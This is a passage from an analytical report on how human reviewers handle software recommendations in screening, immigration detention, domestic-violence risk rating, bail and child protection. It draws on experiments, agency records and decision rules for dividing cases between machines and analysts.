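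Lee and colleagues warn that the result may not hold where reviewers have less expertise or discretion. They cite *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which Kyra Wilson and colleagues found that AI hiring advice influenced people much more strongly. In it, 528 people chose between job candidates with help from simulated AI recommendations. Wilson's team based the racial biases in these recommendations partly on those of real language models. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations were severely biased, people chose candidates of the favoured race up to 90 per cent of the time.

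The contrast with the 55 per cent in the Commission's experiment is large, but the two tasks differed. Wilson's candidates had similar qualifications, so participants had little reason to reject the advice, whereas the Commission's applicants differed in education, income and interview scores. An analyst choosing which of two thin files to open first is in a position closer to that of Wilson's participants, while one with a full file has more grounds to disagree with the advice.

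Language models also give reasons, unlike older scoring systems. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible false statements rather than obvious failures. They also cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Neither hiring experiment tested whether reviewers would notice an omission in a fluent summary of a long file. Failing to notice it would be an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not measure either, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

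### Checking faces that the software proposes

Face matching is much closer to the daily work of screening. When someone applies for a passport in Australia, software compares the photograph with those already on file and returns a list of the closest matches. An officer then checks whether the applicant appears on the list, which could mean they already hold a passport under another name. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a test based on this task, with passport photographs of 17,607 Australians who had agreed to their use in research.

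People are bad at checking the lists of possible matches that face recognition software produces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, found that participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 per cent of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. The task is hard because the software selects faces that resemble the applicant, so even the wrong candidates look plausible. Software has improved since then, so the right face will be on the list more often, but officers still have to pick it out from lookalikes that may be more convincing.

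An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), suggests that ordinary experience does not help. Officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards, and accepted 14 per cent of the cards that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service or training. Highly trained specialists are an exception. In the 2015 study, facial examiners outperformed both the officers and the students by about 20 percentage points.

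Those studies measured how well people compare faces, but other experiments have tested how people do when they also see the software's result. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person, different people or unresolved. The labels were right 60 per cent of the time and wrong 20 per cent. Participants were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the researchers told them to ignore the labels.

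Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, replicated this with 376 volunteers who rated how similar two faces were. A label saying "same" or "different" influenced their ratings equally whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. The volunteers could still tell matching and non-matching pairs apart as well as they could without labels, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match. This makes the bias hard for reviewers to notice in themselves, because they may look carefully at both photographs and still lean towards the label.

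The effect grows when the comparison is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found the same when people had less time. Relying more on the software in these conditions is reasonable, since it is often better than the average person at matching faces and its advice improves people's accuracy overall. But agencies count on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, and reviewers are most likely to follow the software on the hard cases, where their own judgment is weakest.

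### Missing what is hardly ever there

Reviewers may also miss real threats because they see so few of them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures, similar to X-rays of baggage, for tools such as hammers. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when 10 per cent did, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who seldom found one stopped searching sooner.

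Fleck and Mitroff disputed this explanation in 2007. They let participants correct their last answer, and the effect almost vanished, which suggested that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group then found that with images more like real baggage, people still missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. In 2013 the group reported the same tendency in newly trained American airport screeners, so the effect is not confined to students.

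In the invented example of 10 million travellers, about 1 per cent of the alerts sent to the second stage of screening were real threats, the same share as in Wolfe's hardest condition. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of those threats, they would dismiss about 30 attackers, rather than the five the example allowed for. The true figure could be quite different, because reading a file is not the same as searching a picture. But an agency should not assume that reviewers will catch nearly every threat just because they can do so in a training exercise where half the cases are real.

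Software might help here, since boredom does not affect it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that advice from a face recognition system helped people detect rare impostors, though it could also bias them. For a reviewer and the software to do better together than either alone, the reviewer has to correct the software's errors and defer to it when their own judgment is wrong. The few experiments on comparing two faces suggest that people are far from doing this.

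### Why the results differ, and whom they describe

Part of the disagreement comes from what participants knew about the machine's record. Skitka's students had a computer that was nearly always right, while many of Dietvorst's participants had watched a model make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers might therefore trust a name matcher too much, because it is usually right, and dismiss a risk score too quickly, because most of its alerts are false. None of these experiments compared the two tools directly.

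Workload is another difference. The students in the flight simulator had several things to do at once, and people compare faces less accurately when hurried or late in a long session. But the admissions officers were also under pressure, with more applications than before and fewer test scores to go on, and the choice of score hardly affected their decisions. They had plenty of other evidence about each applicant and an established way of weighing it. Extra evidence is not enough by itself, though, because Skitka's students often failed to look at gauges that were always right.

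The effect of stakes is harder to judge because most of these experiments put little at risk. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as a decision became more important. But their own participants risked nothing, the cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part, and the Commission's professionals earned about five euros each. Only the admissions experiment involved decisions that changed someone's life. None of the experiments reproduced the unequal risks a security officer faces, since releasing an attacker could end the officer's career and delaying a harmless traveller rarely does. That imbalance might push officers to accept alerts they doubt.

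How well results from students and online volunteers apply to trained analysts depends on the task. The results seem a fair guide to how well ordinary passport officers compare faces, since the officers performed no better, but not to how well specialist examiners do. They may overstate how often analysts would accept wrong advice, since the cadets followed it less than half as often as the public. Dutch civil servants also differed from other participants, though the scandal may explain that. Cadets and civil servants are closer to analysts than most volunteers are, but they have not spent years resolving alerts. None of these experiments tested how trained threat analysts judge a person's intent from a real file with a machine's recommendation beside it.

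## What have reviewers done inside real agencies?

Agency records are closer to threat analysts' work than experiments are, because they cover trained officials deciding real cases. But most of these records show only how often officials agreed with the software, and an official can agree with good advice after careful thought or without reading it.

### How to read an acceptance rate

Suppose software advises officials on whether to act in each of 1,000 cases, and its advice is right in 950. Three invented offices use it in different ways.

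| Office | What reviewers override | Acceptance rate | Mistakes corrected | Good advice rejected | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the 50 wrong recommendations | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 cases picked at random | 95% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
| C | Nothing | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Offices A and B have the same acceptance rate, but A ends with no mistakes and B with almost twice as many as the software would have made alone, which is worse than Office C, where nobody checks anything. We therefore can't judge reviewers by a high acceptance rate alone, since they should usually accept the advice of a good tool. But a rate far above the tool's accuracy is a bad sign. If the software were right in only 600 cases, an office that accepted 95 per cent of its advice would let through at least 350 mistakes.

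If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. In security work the costs are seldom equal. Suppose that failing to protect someone who is then attacked is *k* times as bad as protecting someone who would have been safe anyway. A reviewer should then order protection whenever the chance of an attack is above:

1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 20, the cutoff is about 5 per cent. Such a reviewer's overrides would be justified even if most of the people they protect were never in danger.

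Judging overrides also requires knowing what happened afterwards, but researchers can't observe whether a detained person would have absconded if released. They can partly address this by comparing strict and lenient officials who handle similar cases. They can also check whether officials' decisions change when a tool's advice suddenly changes. If officials were reaching their own conclusions and just happened to agree with the tool, their decisions should stay much the same.

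### Spain's police and partner violence

The Spanish system VioGén is close to threat assessment because it estimates whether a particular woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. A police officer asks her a set of questions and enters the answers, and the software returns a risk level from negligible to extreme. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes how the level determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater.

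Reviewers rarely change the automatic result. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept it in 95 per cent of cases. Officials gave the same figure a decade later, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers' habits may have stayed the same for ten years, or people may have kept repeating one old measurement.

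The research group Eticas offered the government a free, confidential audit from 2018 onwards. The government took no action, so Eticas worked from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of abuse, and published *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). In its summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas reports that 80 per cent of the women interviewed had problems with the system and that 35 per cent of women knew their score. Women who reached the auditors through a support group may not be typical.

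Eticas also concludes from the 95 per cent figure that the police leave the decision to an algorithm, but the figure can't show that, because officers who thought carefully about every case might agree with a good tool just as often. *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (elDiario.es, 2022) reports a more telling criticism from the audit, that the questions were rigid and left no room for explanation. The audit also found that the system underestimated psychological violence. An officer who asks only the set questions may never hear the fact that would justify raising the risk level.

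The figures on later harm are serious but hard to interpret. The New York Times reported that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of those killings found that the software had rated 55 of the women, or 56 per cent, at negligible or low risk. Interpreting that percentage requires knowing what share of all assessed women were at those levels. If the share were 85 per cent, an invented figure, women at higher levels would have been more than four times as likely to be killed as women at the lower ones. The software would then have detected real differences in danger and still missed most of the deaths. Police protection may also have saved some women at the higher levels, which further complicates the comparison.

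The same article reports that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk said they had been harmed again. The two levels are in the right order, but most people would not call one in seven a low risk. Under the 5 per cent cutoff calculated above, officers would have had reason to give nearly everyone in both groups more protection. More frequent overrides would be a clumsy way to do that, because the problem would be that each level came with too little protection.

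The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported a major overhaul in January 2025. The new police protocol abolished the "negligible" risk level, so every woman who reports abuse now starts at low risk or above. This helps women whose risk the software underrates, even when officers don't notice the error.

Judges in Spain may also use VioGén results when they consider restraining orders. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) reports that in the Basque Country, which has its own tool, the score has been part of court cases since 2010. A judge who sees both the score and a police officer's agreement with it may count them as two opinions, although the officer may simply have accepted the score.

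### How ICE reduced its override rate

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise on whether to detain people who face deportation. It scores how dangerous they are to the public and how likely they are to abscond. In its early years it could recommend release under supervision, detention with the option of paying a bond, or detention without bond. In middling cases it made no recommendation. Supervisors made the final decision in every case, but had to write an explanation only if they rejected the tool's recommendation.

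Kate Evans and Robert Koulish obtained the scoring rules after years of requests and a lawsuit, and published the points for each factor in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). With those points, we can work out how the changes would affect one person. An invented example is a man who crossed the border illegally in 2005. He has two recent traffic convictions, lives with his family in a house he has owned for years, and has a child who is a US citizen.

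| Rules in force from | Danger score | Flight score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 (medium) | −12 (low) | None, supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | 0 (low) | −4 (low) | Release |
| June 2017 | Any | Any | Detain, or supervisor decides |

In 2013, a supervisor who wanted to detain the man had to override the tool and explain why. In 2014, ICE lowered the cutoff for medium danger, and the supervisor could then detain him with no override or explanation on record, although nothing about him had changed. In 2015, ICE also stopped counting minor traffic offences.

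DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention* (2015), an audit by the department's inspector general, covered 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to the end of 2013. Officers overrode the tool in 21.9 per cent of them. The tool made no recommendation in another 18.4 per cent, so officers rejected about 27 per cent of the recommendations they received. ICE replied that, after changes to the scoring, overrides had fallen to 7.6 per cent between January and August 2014, and it used the lower rate to show that the tool had improved.

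Part of that fall came from a sensible correction to the tool. According to Evans and Koulish, the most common reason for overrides in early 2013 was that the tool offered bond to people in expedited removal, a fast-track deportation procedure. Supervisors kept changing this to detention without bond, and ICE corrected the rule. The second most common reason was drink-driving. Some field offices detained everyone with such an offence, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. The tool was supposed to make decisions consistent across the country, but ICE told supervisors that the tool did not replace local bond policy.

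In January 2014 ICE told its offices that the new scoring would better match the decisions supervisors were already making. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had checked whether people the tool rated as low risk had gone on to commit crimes. The inspector general similarly criticized ICE for not measuring how many people recommended for release later absconded. ICE answered that the tool's main aims were consistency and agreement with policy, and that some overrides were desirable. Those aims are reasonable for a policy checklist, but then fewer overrides show only that staff agreed with the checklist more often.

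### What happened when the tool stopped recommending release

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. DHS said it had made the change to follow President Trump's executive order on border security (Defense One, 2018). In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date and found that the release rate fell from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, the rate should have stayed roughly level.

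Officers became only slightly more willing to reject the tool's advice to detain, even though it now gave that advice in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors also overruled officers' decisions to release more often than before, which reversed some of the officers' disagreements with the tool.

This does not show that officers trusted the software, because Hausman also reports that before the change they had rejected well over half of its recommendations to release people but almost none of its recommendations to detain. He suggests that this pattern may reflect their lack of independence, since they answer to managers in a way that judges do not. They may also have read the new advice as an order. When ICE removed the word "release", it also changed the flight-risk scores and sent fewer cases to supervisors, so Hausman cannot say how much of the fall came from the removal. In one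 set of criminal bail cases he cites, by contrast, judges rejected 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

Later work on ICE's records supports parts of this account. *Punishing with Impunity* found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people. *The Human Factor* links departures from the tool's recommendations to enforcement priorities and agents' political preferences.

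In June 2024 the inspector general published another audit, which HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises. ICE had not run the assessment for 33 per cent of the people it detained. Officers released about 10,000 (3 per cent) of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. They had not properly justified the decision in 71 per cent of a sample of these overrides.

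The audit treated those releases as a possible danger to the public, whereas Evans and Koulish objected that the tool led to the detention of far too many people. The 3 per cent figure cannot settle the argument, because a poor explanation does not prove that a release was wrong, and officers who followed the tool did not have to give reasons, so nobody can compare the quality of their explanations.

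### Newer immigration tools

British officials use a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that the system applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff should consider next. The aim is to save staff from searching for the next case. Because this is triage, an official who rejects a recommendation can correct a case the system picked, but not one it left out.

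Officials who reject a recommendation from IPIC, a UK immigration tool, reportedly have to give reasons, while those who accept it do not. Accepting can therefore be quicker for a busy official, and a high acceptance rate might partly reflect that. The campaign group Privacy International obtained IPIC's manuals and training guide and attached them to its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025).

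ICE also developed the Hurricane Score, which estimates how likely someone is to abscond while under supervision. One of its inputs was how much monitoring the person had already received. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, points out that this could create a loop in which closer monitoring raised the score and the higher score justified closer monitoring. An officer who checked the score against the file would find the input accurate and might see no reason to object. This fault is hard to notice one case at a time, but someone who tracked scores over several months could find it. In April 2025, *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* (Shah, 2025) reported that the department had kept the score. By August 2026, Mackler described it as a tool ICE had previously used.

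Another tool searched the text of asylum applications for signs of fraud. According to Mackler, officers need special authorisation before they can raise its findings in an interview, and applicants do not learn that the software flagged them. An innocent applicant might have a simple explanation for matching text, such as a translator who reused phrases, but the officer cannot easily ask. Shah says DHS shut the tool down by the end of 2024, but Mackler writes as though it is still in use.

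Mackler also reports that the DHS inspector general found too little evidence that the department's AI systems met its own rules, including those on testing for effects on privacy and civil rights. The inspector general reviewed governance and did not measure how well officials handled the systems' output.

### Judges and risk scores

Researchers have measured outcomes much better in courts and child protection than in threat assessment. Those settings are only analogies, but they show what officials do with a score when someone can check the results.

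In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases there found that the law noticeably changed the kind of bail judges set, but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. These effects faded over time as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose somewhat with the additional releases.

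The same drift happened faster in a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared cases before and after the change. They found that release without a cash payment rose by 6.5 per cent and detention before trial fell by 8.5 per cent. Neither effect lasted more than two months, so an agency that evaluated the tool after six weeks would have reported a success and missed the reversal.

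Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly assigned whether the court received a defendant's risk score. Having the score made little difference overall to the decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following it without a judge would have made them less accurate. If so, the score's small effect need not be a sign of algorithm aversion, because the court lost no accuracy by giving it little weight.

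A 2023 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang came closest to measuring whether overrides are any good. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But bail judges receive cases more or less at random, so the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges helps to estimate what those detained by stricter judges would have done. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better.

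The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. This is an example of Meehl's broken-leg exception, and it suggests that most people who think they have found one are wrong. An average across all the judges would have hidden the successful ones. Overall override rates could not have identified them either, for the same reason that Offices A and B look alike.

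### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

The most encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates, from county records about the family, how likely a child is to be taken into care. For the highest scores, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

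For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. They reported in 2020 that the workers changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so the workers were not ignoring it. But the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

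The workers did not know about the fault. They had the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves, so a badly wrong score could conflict with the other information they had. Unlike Skitka's students, who could skip the gauges, a hotline worker has to hear the report before deciding anything.

Workers still followed some of the wrong scores. The researchers judged scores against the corrected ones, not against what later happened to the child, so the result shows that people noticed faulty inputs but not that they could outperform a working model. If the model consistently overrates a family's risk because it learned from biased records, the family's score would be the same before and after the correction, so the study would not count it as wrong.

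### Why some officials override and others do not

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance about bad tools. The ICE case strongly supports his point about reassurance. A supervisor was responsible for each decision both before and after June 2017, yet releases fell by half after a change in the software. Officials in Allegheny County and the best bail judges are exceptions to his more general claim that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, since they caught errors that the software could not.

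Reviewers in these cases behaved in roughly three ways. Those in Spain accepted nearly all of their tool's ratings, and ICE officers accepted nearly all advice to detain. Judges in Kentucky and Texas returned to old habits, while hotline staff and a minority of judges made useful overrides. The reviewers' circumstances can explain these patterns without any differences in trust. Judges could return to old habits because no manager could make them follow the score, whereas a supervisor might reverse an ICE officer's decision to release someone. Hotline staff had new information from the caller. A mistaken release also draws more blame than a mistaken detention, which favours detention.

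A counter-terrorism unit resembles ICE more than a court in its chain of command and its fear of letting someone go, so it might accept alerts too readily and override lenient advice too often. This is an inference, because none of these studies covered such a unit, and it differs greatly from the institutions they did cover.

Terrorism analysts have less information than bail judges or Spanish police. Bail courts learn within months whether a defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again, and both happen often. Terrorist attacks are so rare that an analyst may never find out about a single mistaken clearance. The defendant usually appears before the judge and may have a lawyer who disputes the facts, while an analyst often has only a file that the subject has never seen. Spanish police can question the woman in danger, who knows the man, but a terrorist suspect's future victims are usually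 strangers. A bail score also draws on many past cases, which a model of terrorism lacks.

For the same reasons, an agency could not use Angelova and colleagues' method to find out which analysts are good at overriding predictions of terrorist intent. It would need thousands of similar cases, allocated to analysts almost at random, and enough attacks to compare the analysts. In identity checks, however, an agency can learn that a single override was wrong, such as when an analyst rejects a name match and a fingerprint later confirms that the traveller was the listed person.

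## How should cases be divided between machine and analyst?

In agency records, some officials caught errors the software could not, while others made its decisions worse. An agency therefore can't assume adding a reviewer will help. It first has to ask whether the software, the analyst or the two together would make the fewest serious mistakes.

### Does adding a person help?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.

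The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about 55 per cent of the reviews on their own and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's score. With the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time on their own and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

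Newer AI has not removed the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the 2024 review looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of progress. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) found a loss again, this time in experiments with generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and reading for this review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

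In over 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Most agencies arrange review this way. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to draw a conclusion. The 2026 review found better results where the two divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

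*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a Danish field study of 58,765 searches for job candidates at a recruitment company, gives one example of a successful division. Some recruiters looked through the software's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. Their lists treated men and women more equally than the software's lists or those of recruiters who skipped the suggestions. However, the recruiters chose when to use the software, and the study measured gender balance, not the quality of the candidates.

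### When a reviewer adds something

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that if the machine is more accurate than the person, the two together can beat the machine alone only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. This assumes that whenever the person and the machine agree, their shared answer becomes the final decision.

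They checked this against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often clinicians were right when the AI disagreed and they kept their own answer.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 83% | 73% | 78% | 39% |
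| Heart traces | 70% | 59% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 80% | 76% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 81% | 78% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 73% | 77% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 83% |

Clinicians and AI together beat either alone only in the last three studies. In the other four, the AI was better than the clinicians, who overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI answers, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about real medical software. The condition is also arithmetic, so an agency can use it to decide what to count but not to work out how to make its reviewers better.

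To meet the condition, a reviewer needs information the machine lacks, such as a passport number, and has to be able to tell when the machine is wrong. An agency cannot fill in the last column for predictions about intent, because it seldom learns whether the machine or the reviewer was right.

### A rule for referring a case

Since reviewing everything can make results worse, an agency needs a rule for which cases to send to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, which could reject an unclear character and leave it for a person to read instead of guessing. Under Chow's "reject option", the machine refers a case to a person when the expected harm from a machine error outweighs the burden of a review.

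For threat assessment, let *p* be the chance that a person is a threat, *M* the cost of clearing a real threat, *W* the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless person, and *r* the cost of a review. Clearing someone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and refusing them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. The software should refer the case if:

*r* < *p* × *M* and *r* < (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose that a review counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrong refusal as 20 and a missed threat as 10,000. The software should then clear anyone whose chance of being a threat is below 1 in 10,000, refuse anyone above 95 per cent and refer everyone in between to an analyst. In the invented example of 10 million travellers, someone without an alert has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being a threat, so the software should clear them. For someone with an alert, the chance is about 1 in 100. The expected loss is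 about 100 units from clearing them and about 20 from refusing them, compared with 1 from a review, so the software should refer them.

The answer depends heavily on the cost of a missed threat. If officials set it above 10 million units, they would have to review every traveller under Chow's rule. At five minutes each, that is about 833,000 hours of work, and a government might well consider a major attack worse than that. But the rule assumes that reviewers are always right. A reviewer who spent five minutes on the file of an attacker whom no database mentions would almost never discover the plot, so most of those hours would achieve nothing.

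Learning to defer drops this assumption. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed it in 2018. The software learns from past cases both how often it errs on a given kind of case and how often the reviewer does. It refers a case only if:

expected cost of the machine's error > cost of review + expected cost of the reviewer's error

Suppose that any error costs 100 units and a review still costs 1. On a certain kind of name match, the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and an analyst with access to passport records is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Leaving the case to the software costs 5 units on average and referring it costs 2, so the analyst should review it. On blurred photographs, the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the analyst 40 per cent, so leaving the case to the software costs 20 units on average and referring it costs 41. Chow's rule would refer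 both cases because the software's confidence is low on both. Learning to defer would refer only the name match, because the analyst is less reliable than the software on the photographs.

An agency can build such a system only if it has records of past cases that include the machine's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. It can assemble these records for identity checks, but not for terrorist intent. Estimates of the reviewer's error rate also go out of date when staff leave or when analysts who used to see a mixture of cases start to receive only the difficult ones. Campagner and colleagues also cite a proof that finding the best division is computationally infeasible in general, so designers have to settle for approximations.

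### What 10,099 alerts cost to review

The software in the invented example raised 10,099 alerts, of which 99 were correct. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each would take about 842 hours. If two million people flew each day, the software would raise that many alerts every five days. To keep up, 21 analysts would have to review alerts for eight hours a day without a break.

Suppose that these analysts keep 90 per cent of the true alerts and reject 95 per cent of the false ones. They still pass on 500 harmless people along with 89 threats, so only about 15 per cent of the people they pass on are threats. They also dismiss 10 threats, on top of the one the software missed.

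Better software could save far more work than faster analysts could. The table keeps the analysts' accuracy the same and reduces only the share of harmless travellers whom the software flags.

| False positive rate | Alerts | Hours of review | Threats passed on | Harmless people passed on | Share who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,099 | 842 | 89 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 1,099 | 92 | 89 | 50 | 64% |
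| 0.001% | 199 | 17 | 89 | 5 | 95% |

The lower rows are somewhat optimistic because an improved matcher would remove the easy mistakes first. The remaining false alerts would be the closest lookalikes, which analysts also find hardest to reject. Even so, an agency that can cut false alerts by adding birth dates should do so before hiring more reviewers.

A second analyst is a less attractive remedy. Another person with the same accuracy, spending half an hour on each of the 589 remaining cases, would need a further 295 hours. About 80 threats and 25 harmless people would remain, and the two reviews together would have dismissed 19 threats. In practice, the second analyst would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes unless the extra half-hour went into finding new facts.

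### Software may clear, only officials may refuse

Many governments let software approve applicants but allow only an official to refuse them. They do this because most applicants are harmless and benefit from a quick approval, while anyone who faces a refusal gets a human decision. Under Chow's rule, software could also refuse people when its confidence was high enough, so this design gives up some efficiency to protect applicants.

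The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply this design to visitors from 59 countries who do not need a visa. Yekaterina Orlova, as a US citizen, would need an authorisation for a holiday in Paris. The system's founding law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), requires software to compare her application with police, border and asylum databases, a special watch list and a set of risk indicators. If the software finds nothing, it will issue the authorisation without any official seeing her application.

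If there is a hit, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, has 12 hours to check whether it concerns her. If it doesn't, the unit deletes the hit and, unless there is another, the software issues the authorisation. If the hit does concern her, or her identity is still in doubt, the case goes to a national unit in one of the 30 participating countries. In *ETIAS/EES*, Frontex expects about 97 per cent of applications to go through automatically and 3 per cent to need manual review. Officials would then review 300,000 of 10 million applications, almost 30 times the number of alerts in the invented example. The 97 per cent is a forecast, and the hits will also concern illegal immigration and disease.

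How much the national official decides depends on the type of hit. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* forbids any automatic decision based on a risk indicator and requires an individual assessment. But the official must refuse if the EU's shared police database lists the applicant's passport as stolen or contains a country's order to keep the applicant out. A person signs such a refusal but has no choice about it, just as airline staff have no choice when a passenger is on the No Fly List. The law does correct one weakness of the American and British immigration tools. Officials must record their reasons whether they approve or refuse, so agreeing with an alert will be no quicker than rejecting it.

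ETIAS is not yet running. Frontex's page still says it will start in the last quarter of 2026, but in August Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll out of the ETIAS travel permit* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. In November, Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* found no official date, although Czech and Polish embassies had announced a launch in 2027.

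Canada has used a similar division for years, with software and officers handling different questions. In 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using statistical models to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. It has since extended this to all visitor visa applications from abroad (IRCC, 2022). The software can also decide that a routine applicant is eligible. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), an officer then checks for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. The department's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* adds that none of its AI tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

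This division gives software the question with many past examples and leaves the threat assessment to a person, but the department does not always follow it. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that for some types of application, rules written by officers automate every approval decision, including the one on admissibility, which covers security.

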